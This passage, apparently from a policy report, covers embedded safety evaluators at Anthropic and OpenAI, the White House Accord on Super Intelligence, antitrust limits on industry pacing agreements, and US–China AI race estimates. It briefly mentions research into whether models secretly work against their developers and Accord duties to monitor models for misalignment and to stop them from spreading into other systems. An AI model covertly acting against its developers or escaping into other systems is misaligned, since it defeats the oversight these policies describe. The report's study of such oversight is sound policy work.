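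Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, so these terms may be the result of hard bargaining. Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The terms quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and the evaluators' own announcements show that OpenAI's programme is more limited. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project.

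| Evaluator and company | What it studies | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A narrower study than METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Can publish what employees say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
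| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. thezvi welcomes the studies but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which he considers an evaluator's main job. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired regard the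 programme as a retreat from Altman's pledge.

Even so, the programme is an improvement on what came before. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that investigators of the Hugging Face attack spent only six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or incomplete. The article is highly critical of the new arrangements, and the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Apollo Research can also tell the public when OpenAI refuses to confirm something and how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions.

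Both companies choose their own evaluators, which raises the same doubt about leniency as the Illinois audits. METR reduces this problem by taking no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Goodfire's independence is more doubtful. A report cited by thezvi says OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and thezvi compares Goodfire's role to contract work.

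To enforce a pacing agreement, an evaluator would have to detect quickly that a company had exceeded an agreed limit. The evaluators at OpenAI have a different job, which is to study whether models misbehave and whether the company would notice. METR's broader access at Anthropic might also let it check a limit, but the companies would first have to agree on one.

### Talks about a standards body

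Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a common standards body before Amodei published his essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, confirmed on 15 September that the three had been talking about safety for several weeks and said they needed no antitrust exemption to do so. Asianet Newsable, citing Bloomberg, reported that the talks seemed to concern cooperation on safety rather than an agreement to slow or halt development.

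The companies modeled their planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which the US securities industry oversees its own brokers. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of that report by 李, gives the most detail. The new body would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting incidents, and accredit auditors. It would also spell out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises. If it did this well, it could settle disputes like the one over Google's safety report.

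The White House had considered creating a public-private regulator and drafted an order, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. This weakens the comparison with FINRA. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it, whereas a company could leave a purely voluntary body as soon as its standards became expensive to follow.

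Membership was also unsettled. The organisers did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or most open-source developers, although the standards could later cover their models if the models became capable enough. Some people in the industry feared that the standards would keep competitors out. Under a pacing agreement, by contrast, a capable company that stayed out could take the lead while the members held back.

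Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the Paris call for AI safety and security in November, along with eight other AI companies, Canada, France and four other countries. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the pledge.

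### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers more of the leading American companies. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Zuckerberg and Huang signed, although they had opposed the earlier plan for a regulator.

The Accord sets out four layers of controls and audits, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length. The Accord originally had no deadlines, but administration officials met the companies on 3 December and agreed on dates, which CNA lists.

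| Layer | What each company promised | What is due |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models for dangerous capabilities and misalignment, and stop them from entering other systems in unintended ways | A plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Team formed by 31 December 2026 |
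| Outside auditor or evaluator | Have an independent organisation assess the controls | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the work and receive the reports | First review of compliance by 31 January 2027, as an aim |

Some of these deadlines are weaker than they look. By the end of December, the companies only have to announce "a roadmap and timeline" for the technical controls, according to the White House, as quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). The controls could come much later. And if each company writes its own minimum standards, the companies will not share a common minimum.

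The Accord has no penalties. Infosecurity Magazine reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), self-policing. The signatories acknowledge that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but say they will carry them out regardless. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that, for now, they have no common auditor or single method of testing.

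Anthropic and OpenAI had outside evaluators in place before the December meeting, and OpenAI presents its programme as part of keeping the Accord. thezvi finds this plausible but thinks the programme falls well short of what Altman promised on 12 September. If he is right on both points, the Accord commits OpenAI to less than it had already pledged. It may still achieve something if it leads the other four signatories to hire auditors who can publish what they find.

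All four layers concern what happens inside a single company, and none limits how fast the company may develop AI. Gan therefore concludes that the Accord would not slow the race.

Amodei had proposed embedded evaluators as the first step towards an agreement on the speed of AI development. By October, CNA was reporting that AI companies promoted them as a way to develop AI safely without slowing down. Zuckerberg had suggested in September that the industry did not need to slow down, and he could therefore welcome the Accord as "a significant positive step" consistently with that view.

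## Antitrust law and the risk of a cartel

AI companies may have avoided agreeing to limit how fast they develop AI partly because such an agreement could violate antitrust law. A cartel is a group of competitors that agree not to compete, usually on price or output. If a court decided that the agreement had created a cartel, the companies could face government lawsuits, private claims for three times the damage they caused and, in clear cases, criminal charges.

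### Why a joint slowdown can break the law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law since 1890, bans agreements in restraint of trade. Nearly every contract restrains trade in some way, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. Some agreements, such as those between competitors to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output, almost always harm customers. Courts treat these as illegal per se, which means they do not consider justifications for them. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

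The law firm Holland & Knight explains that an agreement to slow down resembles an agreement to restrict output. Competitors would promise to release fewer models, release weaker ones, or delay their releases. Customers would wait longer for better products, and no company would have to worry about a rival offering them sooner.

A safety motive may not protect a pacing agreement from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court replied that a defendant may argue that an agreement promotes competition, but not that competition is bad for the public. The case for pacing is close to the argument the Court rejected, since it rests on the claim that competition makes AI unsafe.

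Felstead notes that courts sometimes do not automatically condemn an agreement if they have little experience with agreements of that type, or if the product could not exist without cooperation, as when sports teams agree on the rules of the game. AI companies could argue that courts lack experience with pacing agreements, but not that their product depends on one, because they already sell AI without it. Even under the rule of reason, they would have to overcome the 1978 decision.

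A company can legally slow down by itself, because Section 1 applies only to agreements. It can also copy a rival's caution if the two have no understanding between them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms could therefore pace each other legally if each expected the other to do so. But when racing and pacing are both equilibria, firms may need to talk to get from one to the other, and that conversation could make their restraint illegal.

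### Four kinds of cooperation

The legal risk depends on how much freedom to compete the companies give up. The table ranks four kinds of cooperation, based on Felstead, Holland & Knight, and a legal analysis published by Mondaq.

| Cooperation | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat data | Low | Technical details of attacks and weaknesses reveal little about prices or business plans |
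| Common tests | Low to moderate | Tests can make products better, but they can also shut out competitors or reveal unreleased models |
| Joint release thresholds | High | Companies give up some of their freedom to decide when to release a model |
| Limits on the pace of development | Highest | Companies agree directly to produce less, or to produce it later |

Even a low antitrust risk can deter companies from cooperating. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, a Just Security article by two legal experts, discusses distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of someone else's. American companies accuse Chinese ones of doing this on a large scale. The director of the Frontier Model Forum testified that its members had been cautious about even discussing how to detect distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. The article calls for some caution,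 because the two experts helped develop the legislation they recommend. Companies may also have commercial reasons to keep such information to themselves, but stopping distillation is in every member's interest, so rivalry alone does not easily explain their reluctance.

The antitrust risk of a joint release threshold depends on its design. Felstead examines a scheme in which every developer pauses similar work when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. If the developers sign a contract with each other, a court could well find it automatically illegal. They would have a better argument for being judged under the rule of reason if each signed separately with the same independent auditor, which used objective tests and told them all when to pause. Even then, one developer's failure would stop another's work. A threshold that held back only the model that failed would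 look more like an ordinary safety standard.

Companies that pause because the law requires it do not violate antitrust law. This is an important advantage of regulating individual developers, since the government can impose a limit that companies might not be allowed to agree on themselves. Informal encouragement from officials does not protect companies in the same way. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had jointly propped up petrol prices, and held that tacit approval from government employees would have given them no immunity. White House officials therefore gave Anthropic, Google and OpenAI little legal protection when they told the companies to agree on standards among themselves.

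Amodei's plan begins with the step that carries the least antitrust risk. Each company can invite outside evaluators without consulting its competitors.

### Routes to legal certainty

Companies that want to know in advance whether they may cooperate have several options, most of which cover safety research better than a slowdown.

| Route | What it offers | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
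| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Rule-of-reason treatment and lower damages for registered joint ventures and standards bodies | Informal cooperation, and probably a bare agreement to slow down |
| Justice Department business review | A statement of whether the department intends to challenge a proposed arrangement | Lawsuits by states and private parties |
| Guidance like the 2014 cybersecurity statement | A general explanation of what federal enforcers consider lawful | Lawsuits by others, and limits on pace unless the guidance addresses them |
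| Defense Production Act, Section 708 | A defence for voluntary agreements that the president initiates for national defence | Agreements that companies start themselves |
| Banks–Schiff proposal | A defence for sharing information about listed risks and for joint delays that reduce them | Anything done for other purposes. Congress has not passed it |

The research act suits projects with a contract and a budget, but a researcher who finds a dangerous weakness may need to call a competitor the same day. The act also protects a standards body but not the companies that take part in it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could therefore still face triple damages for what they agree in the standards authority they are planning.

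Business reviews often take months, as Just Security points out. That is too slow for an urgent threat but might be acceptable for a pacing agreement, which companies would take months to negotiate anyway.

Federal enforcers used to provide more general guidance. Under guidelines issued in 2000, they presumed that a collaboration was lawful if its members together had no more than 20 per cent of the market. They withdrew the guidelines in 2024 and have since asked for advice on replacing them. In *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the think tank ITIF argues for restoring the 20 per cent rule. The rule would be little use for pacing, because the leading developers' combined share would almost certainly exceed the limit.

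The 2014 statement on cybersecurity is a more promising model. It reassured companies that sharing technical information about threats was unlikely to break the law. But many companies remained nervous, and in December 2015 Congress wrote the protection into law. A similar statement on AI could cover sharing information about weaknesses, incidents and defences, but that is very different from agreeing when to release a model.

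Section 708 is less well known and offers stronger protection. The attorney general must find that an agreement is necessary for national defence and that no less restrictive alternative would work. The government must also normally publish the agreement. According to Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight*, President Trump has used Section 708 in his second term for munitions and nuclear energy. He could try to use it for AI, though no published court decision explains how far the protection extends.

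### The Banks–Schiff proposal

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) in July. It lists six kinds of risk, including help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, and AI that dangerously improves itself. The bill would let companies share information about these risks and agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI to reduce them, so it could cover a pacing agreement.

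Just Security gives an example of how companies might use the bill. An executive order asks developers to let the government examine new models for 30 days before release. A company that alone offered 90 days would release its model two months later than it had to, while its competitors released theirs after 30 days. Under the bill, several companies could agree to offer 90 days.

Developers would have to notify the Justice Department before starting a joint delay but would not need its approval. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and almost entirely to reduce a listed risk. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop the delay, but would have to show that it was likely to increase the listed risks overall. Since the list includes the development of dangerous AI by hostile countries, a government that feared losing its lead could use this power against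 a pacing agreement.

The strict test of purpose makes the bill harder to abuse but also less reassuring to companies. A leading company would usually gain commercially if its rivals slowed down, and a plaintiff would search its emails for evidence that it intended this. A cautious company lawyer might still advise against signing.

The safeguards also have two gaps. The bill's explicit ban on price-fixing, dividing markets and boycotts applies to its protection for sharing information, but not to its separate protection for joint delays. Companies that fixed prices as part of a delay would probably fail the test of purpose, but Congress could remove the doubt by extending the ban to joint delays. The bill also keeps notices to the Justice Department secret, so customers and excluded competitors might never learn about an agreement that affected them.

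Banks and Schiff first tried to add the proposal to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. They filed it as an amendment on 13 July, according to the Congressional Record. That version protected the exchange of information to coordinate a delay, whereas the later bill explicitly protects the agreement itself. The Senate did not take up the amendment because a vote to begin debate on the defence bill failed on 14 July for unrelated reasons. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its own defence bill on 22 July.

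Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year. But on 1 December Congress still had no final text, so the exemption was not law and the final bill might not include it. Lau and colleagues describe continuing negotiations over what to add, with a strong push for tighter controls on chip exports to China. The separate bill faces the same January deadline as the FRONTIER Act.

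### Who thinks companies need an exemption

Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would need government support, perhaps "with government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". Chris Lehane of OpenAI said the companies needed no exemption for their talks. These positions are compatible because Lehane was defending discussions about safety. Amodei also wanted to coordinate limits on computing power, training runs and the use of AI to improve AI, and such limits carry much more legal risk.

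Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in September, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." His predecessor Lina Khan argued that existing laws already deal with dangerous or defective products. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said companies could make their products safe without coordinating. He added that genuine cooperation on safety needed no exemption because antitrust law did not forbid it.

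Kanter's argument is convincing for sharing threat data and for much joint testing. It is less convincing for agreements on the pace of development, because it assumes that each developer can be careful alone without falling too far behind. People who blame competition for unsafe development deny this. Khan's argument amounts to a case for regulating each developer, but product law mostly acts after someone has been hurt, which is too late to prevent a catastrophe.

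The current head of the antitrust division, Stanley Woodward, also thought existing law could accommodate safety work, but he was more encouraging. He offered to meet with any leading AI company that had a concern, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance.

Most of the antitrust experts in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance or quick business reviews. The Chamber, a business lobby group, published their answers in November without saying who had written which. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition. Another preferred to regulate AI before it causes harm, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the incentive to prevent it.

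One expert thought that the 1978 engineers' case might prevent agencies and courts from weighing safety against competition at all. The expert feared that if they could do so for AI, they would soon have to consider many other social goals. The expert still preferred guidance to an exemption, because agencies can revise guidance more easily than Congress can revise a law. But guidance cannot overrule the Supreme Court, so if the expert is right about the 1978 case, companies that want a binding agreement on pace need legislation.

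### Protecting the leading companies

AI companies can profit from slowing down even when it makes nobody safer. Suppose three companies each spend $20 billion a year on new models, mainly to keep up with each other. If they all skip a year, each saves $20 billion while its customers keep paying for the old models. The companies gain the same amount whether or not the new models would have been dangerous.

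A newcomer could ruin this arrangement by releasing a better model, so members of a cartel benefit from rules that keep newcomers out. Ferguson's remark about moats makes sense in this light, since an exemption would let the leading companies stop competing with each other and regulation could protect them from everyone else. A real safety agreement has the same weakness, because a newcomer that ignores it could build the dangerous system. Covering every capable developer would therefore make either a safety agreement or a cartel more effective.

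Regulating each developer can also protect large companies. A $10 million audit would cost a company with $500 million in revenue 2 per cent of that revenue, but would cost a company with $20 billion only 0.05 per cent. Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting small companies from the main duties, as Illinois and New York do. Saxena reports that the FRONTIER Act would place the lightest duties on companies that only use other developers' AI tools.

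Leaving the law unclear has a similar effect. The investment firm a16z, which funds start-ups and so has an interest in the matter, argues in its *Response to the FTC DOJ Request for Comment* (2026) that vague antitrust rules are hardest on small companies. Defending even a lawful collaboration in court can be extremely expensive. Large developers can also share information through the Frontier Model Forum, which has no start-up members.

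Expensive safety duties may leave fewer companies in the market, but those that remain can still compete on speed. A pacing agreement limits that competition directly, even if no company leaves. Justifying it therefore requires stronger evidence that the slowdown prevents serious harm.

### What would separate a safety agreement from a cartel

A safety agreement should slow companies down only while there is a danger to fix. Its limits should depend on test results and end when a developer shows that it has solved the problem. Companies that wanted a cartel would prefer a fixed delay, which would protect their profits regardless of the test results. An expiry date would also require members to justify renewing the agreement.

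An independent body should set the tests and check the results. Companies would then have no reason to tell each other their release dates, prices, customers or spending. The evaluators would need to report only whether each company was below the limit.

Any developer that meets the same safety conditions should be free to join the agreement and release its models. Members should continue to compete on price, features and customers. They should also have to show that they are using the delay for safety work, for example by moving staff and computing power to it. Companies that kept the savings would have trouble explaining how the delay made anyone safer.

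Finally, the government should know about the agreement from the start and be able to sue to stop it. The Banks–Schiff proposal provides for both, but not for independent tests, open membership or an expiry date. Publishing the agreement's terms would let customers and competitors point out abuses that officials miss.

### Europe and Australia

EU competition law explicitly forbids anticompetitive agreements that limit technical development, under Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required, though it did not accuse them of fixing prices. The case also shows that an agreement about technology can make products more harmful.

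The treaty does allow agreements that promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary and preserve enough competition. Joint safety research could meet these conditions fairly easily. A pacing agreement between all the leading developers might fail the last condition. Companies usually have to judge for themselves whether an agreement qualifies, and the Commission can fine them up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover if they are wrong.

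Australia also bans agreements between competitors to restrict output, but its competition regulator can authorise one in advance if the public benefit outweighs the harm. In 2020, for example, it let supermarkets work together to keep food and other essentials in stock during the pandemic. The regulator consults the public, can attach conditions, and can count safety as a benefit in its own right. Authorisation also protects companies from private lawsuits under Australian competition law. An authorisation is close to the waiver Amodei asked for, but it would not protect companies in an American court.

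## Competition between the United States and China

Congress could make every American developer slow down, or let them agree to do so among themselves, but neither step would bind a Chinese company working in China. Opponents of a slowdown therefore argue that it would give China the lead. Their objection applies to both approaches, since a month's delay sets a developer back equally whether a law or an agreement causes it.

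### The objection and Beijing's reply

In September 2026 President Trump described calls for the government to slow AI as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would cost the country its competitive edge. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold AI companies accountable but thought it important to stay ahead. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reports both remarks in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* and credits them to Reuters. David Sacks, who used to lead Trump's AI policy, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

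The objection is weaker against ordinary safety duties than against pacing. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* calls the main safety proposals relatively cheap. These include publishing a safety policy, protecting whistleblowers and testing whether a model could help cause mass casualties. The Illinois and New York laws mostly contain duties of this kind.

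Companies also have their own reasons to talk about China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the argument back to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that the United States would fall behind if it restricted American work on technologies such as facial recognition. An argument that suits the companies can still be correct, so it matters how large the American lead is and how much a slowdown would shrink it.

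Beijing has not offered to slow down either. Amodei's September essay also called for keeping advanced chips out of China. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and all parties should work together. Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". In Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer says she thinks the Chinese government takes the risks seriously but does not accept that its own progress is the problem.

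China could slow its companies if it chose to. Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI policy, says in ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment* that in 2023 Chinese companies held back models for three to six months while regulators wrote their first rules for generative AI. Most of the testing China now requires is for political and social content, but regulators could use the same system to check for dangerous capabilities. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, and warns that an American race could provoke it to start.

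### When the country behind takes risks

A slowdown would also change how dangerous the race is, because it would narrow the gap between the two countries. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a preliminary paper, models two states racing to deploy a technology that could harm both. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and can see its rival's level. In each period, it can wait and perhaps learn more, or deploy any version of the technology that its knowledge allows.

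More powerful versions of an AI system are more likely to give a state a decisive advantage. They are also more likely to cause a disaster, unless the state has reached the highest level of knowledge, at which it can deploy them safely. Below that level, a state that knows more can deploy the same version at less risk. Losing is worse when the states are more hostile to each other, but a disaster is always worse than losing for both.

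A simplified example with invented numbers shows when the state that is behind, the laggard, will gamble. Suppose each state values winning at 0, losing at −60 and a disaster at −100. If the laggard deploys the best version of its AI now, it has a 30 per cent chance of winning and a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster. In the remaining 50 per cent of cases, nothing happens and the leader wins later. The laggard gambles because deploying now has an average payoff of −50, while waiting leads to a certain loss, valued at −60.

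The laggard would wait if it rated the harm of losing at only 30, because the expected harm of gambling would then be 35. It would also wait if its technology had only a 5 per cent chance of winning, because the expected harm of gambling would then be 65. A laggard is therefore dangerous when it strongly wants to avoid losing and has a real chance of winning by being reckless.

The leader may respond by taking risks of its own. Suppose it can deploy before the laggard. Its safer version has a 49 per cent chance of winning and a 1 per cent chance of disaster, while its most powerful version has a 52 per cent chance of winning and a 20 per cent chance of disaster. If neither state ends the race, the leader wins later without risk. The table shows the leader's average loss.

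| Leader's choice | If the laggard waits | If the laggard gambles |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 38 |
| Deploy the safer version first | 1 | 20 |
| Deploy the most powerful version first | 20 | 31 |

A leader facing a patient laggard waits until the technology is safe. If the leader expects the laggard to gamble, it deploys its safer version early to end the race first. Stafford and colleagues find that in other cases the leader deploys its most powerful version.

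If the laggard catches up, it can deploy the same version with a 1 per cent risk of disaster rather than 20 per cent. When enmity is high and the laggard's technology works reasonably well, a close race can therefore be safer than one with a clear leader. When enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is weak, the laggard waits while it is behind, and the danger rises as it catches up. If enmity is low enough, neither state deploys until it can do so safely.

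Amodei wants democracies to have as large a lead as possible, so that they have time to pace AI development. In a model by Stafford and colleagues, a larger lead makes the race safer if the laggard gives up, but can make it more dangerous if the laggard still has a chance of winning. Stafford and colleagues warn against using this result to decide whether to help or hinder either country. They suggest that reducing enmity may work better, since it never increases the risk in their model.

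The model fits some military uses of AI better than commercial competition, because the race ends when one side wins a decisive advantage. It also assumes that each state knows how far ahead the other is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so a government could gamble because it wrongly believes it is losing.

### How far behind China is

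In December 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk published an analysis of how a slowdown would affect the American lead. It starts from an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk summarizes the lag as six to seven months.

The lag is this short partly because Chinese companies learn from American ones. They distil American models and can buy training data more cheaply once it is a few months old. They also learn from published research, leaks and theft. ChinaTalk calls all of this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader.

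ChinaTalk uses work by the think tank IFP to estimate how much Chinese companies gain from drafting, or following American companies closely. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the Chinese ones. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, IFP estimates that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP thinks distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. ChinaTalk concludes that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting.

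Other estimates of the present lag vary, partly because they measure different things:

| Estimate | What it implies |
|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, from dozens of AI tests | About 6.5 months |
| David Sacks | Six to nine months |
| A co-founder of the Chinese company Zhipu, who expected a Chinese equal to Anthropic's Claude Mythos by the end of 2026 | About nine months |
| The think tank IAPS, which expected one in February 2027 | About 11 months |
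| The 2026 Stanford AI Index, cited by Global Times | A 2.7 per cent difference in performance |

The two Mythos figures are measured from March 2026, when METR evaluated an early version of the model. They are forecasts about one model known for its hacking ability, so they may not apply to AI in general. But a longer lag is plausible, because Epoch counts from public release and American companies often keep their best models private for months. ChinaTalk's analyst would add two months to the American lead for this reason, making it about nine months.

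The Stanford figure is consistent with the others, because a small difference in test scores can take months to close, and scores bunch together when the best models score near the maximum.

### What limits on inputs would cost

ChinaTalk first considers limits on the resources American companies use to develop AI, such as computing power. It expects such limits to use up much of the American lead over China, but probably not all of it, because each further step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. A company that gives up half its computing power therefore loses much less than half its progress.

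As a rough calculation from the IFP figures, if a 16-fold advantage in computing power is worth 13 months, each of its four doublings is worth a little over three months. The result also depends on how drafting changes as the lead shrinks. Chinese companies might still recover 6.5 months, or, with less to copy, they might recover only half of whatever lead computing power produces.

| Computing power American companies keep | Their advantage over China | Lead if drafting recovers 6.5 months | Lead if drafting recovers half |
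|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 times | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 times | 3.3 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 4 times | None | 3.3 months |

These figures support ChinaTalk's conclusion for a moderate cut but not for a very large one. They also apply only to a single cut, after which both countries' computing power grows at the same rate. If American computing power were instead frozen while China's doubled every year, the American advantage would fall from 16 times to 4 times in two years. A limit meant to preserve the lead would have to rise as China's computing power grew.

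The American advantage may change. The figure of 16 includes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that on 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. If the rule works, the advantage should grow, though smuggled chips would reduce it.

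Limits on using AI to automate AI research are harder to assess. The 13-month estimate comes from a period when people did most of the research. If AI systems can do much of it, a country that allows this might progress faster with fewer chips. ChinaTalk also reports that China is closest to the United States in agentic coding, in which AI writes and runs software with little supervision. Automated research depends heavily on this skill, so the average lag may overstate how far ahead the United States is in automating research.

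### What release delays would cost

In ChinaTalk's other scenario, American companies can keep building at full speed but must test new models for longer before release. On the figures above, if an American company releases a model as soon as it is finished, a Chinese company matches it 6.5 months later with drafting, or 13 months later without it.

If the American company waits six months before releasing the model, the Chinese company can't start learning from it until then, so the American lead in finished models almost doubles, from 6.5 to 12.5 months. Customers still get the Chinese model 6.5 months after the American one. With a ten-month delay, the Chinese company would match the model on its own 13 months after the American company finished it, and the lead in released models would fall to three months.

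This calculation favours delays, because it assumes that Chinese companies learn only from released models. A delay would not stop them from stealing a model, hearing about a new technique or buying the same training data. The evidence on distillation is also scarce, as ChinaTalk acknowledges. If drafting gains China only two months, it would be 8.5 months behind without drafting, and a six-month delay would cut the lead in released models to 2.5 months.

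If better defences against copying hold, China's lag should grow towards 13 months without any slowdown. That would leave more room for limits on computing power, but delaying releases would bring little further benefit. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. Resellers in China still offer access to its models, and hiding a model's reasoning does not hide the code it writes or the actions it takes.

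ChinaTalk does not count release delays as pacing because they don't slow the growth of capabilities. A company could use an unreleased model to help build the next one. Delays suit people who want each product tested properly, but they do little about the danger of powerful AI inside the companies.

ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably regulate AI on its own without losing its lead. This conclusion is reasonable for safety duties, release delays of a few months and moderate limits on computing power. An indefinite halt would eventually erase any lead if China continued developing AI.

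Even a reliable estimate might not settle the political argument. Amodei accepts that democracies cannot slow down by more than their lead. But in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian found that nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. She argues that fear of China leads people to believe selective evidence that it is catching up, so "get ahead first" can become a permanent reason not to slow down. Congress could avoid this by deciding in advance how small the lead must become before it relaxes a limit.

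### What the two governments have agreed

After Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting due by November. The two countries would also set up a channel to warn each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to require a warning or what each side would have to tell the other.

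Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed both the dialogue and the channel. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

The channel will be of little use if governments don't learn about incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each country first needs to make its main AI companies report serious incidents. An AI agent breaking into computers in the other country would be an obvious reason for a warning, but the Illinois and New York laws may not require its developer to report the break-in. Schaefer doubts that China would share what it knew, and thinks its handling of COVID-19 suggests it would close itself off after a major incident.

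On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would require little of either country, because each can explain how it tests models without revealing how good they are.

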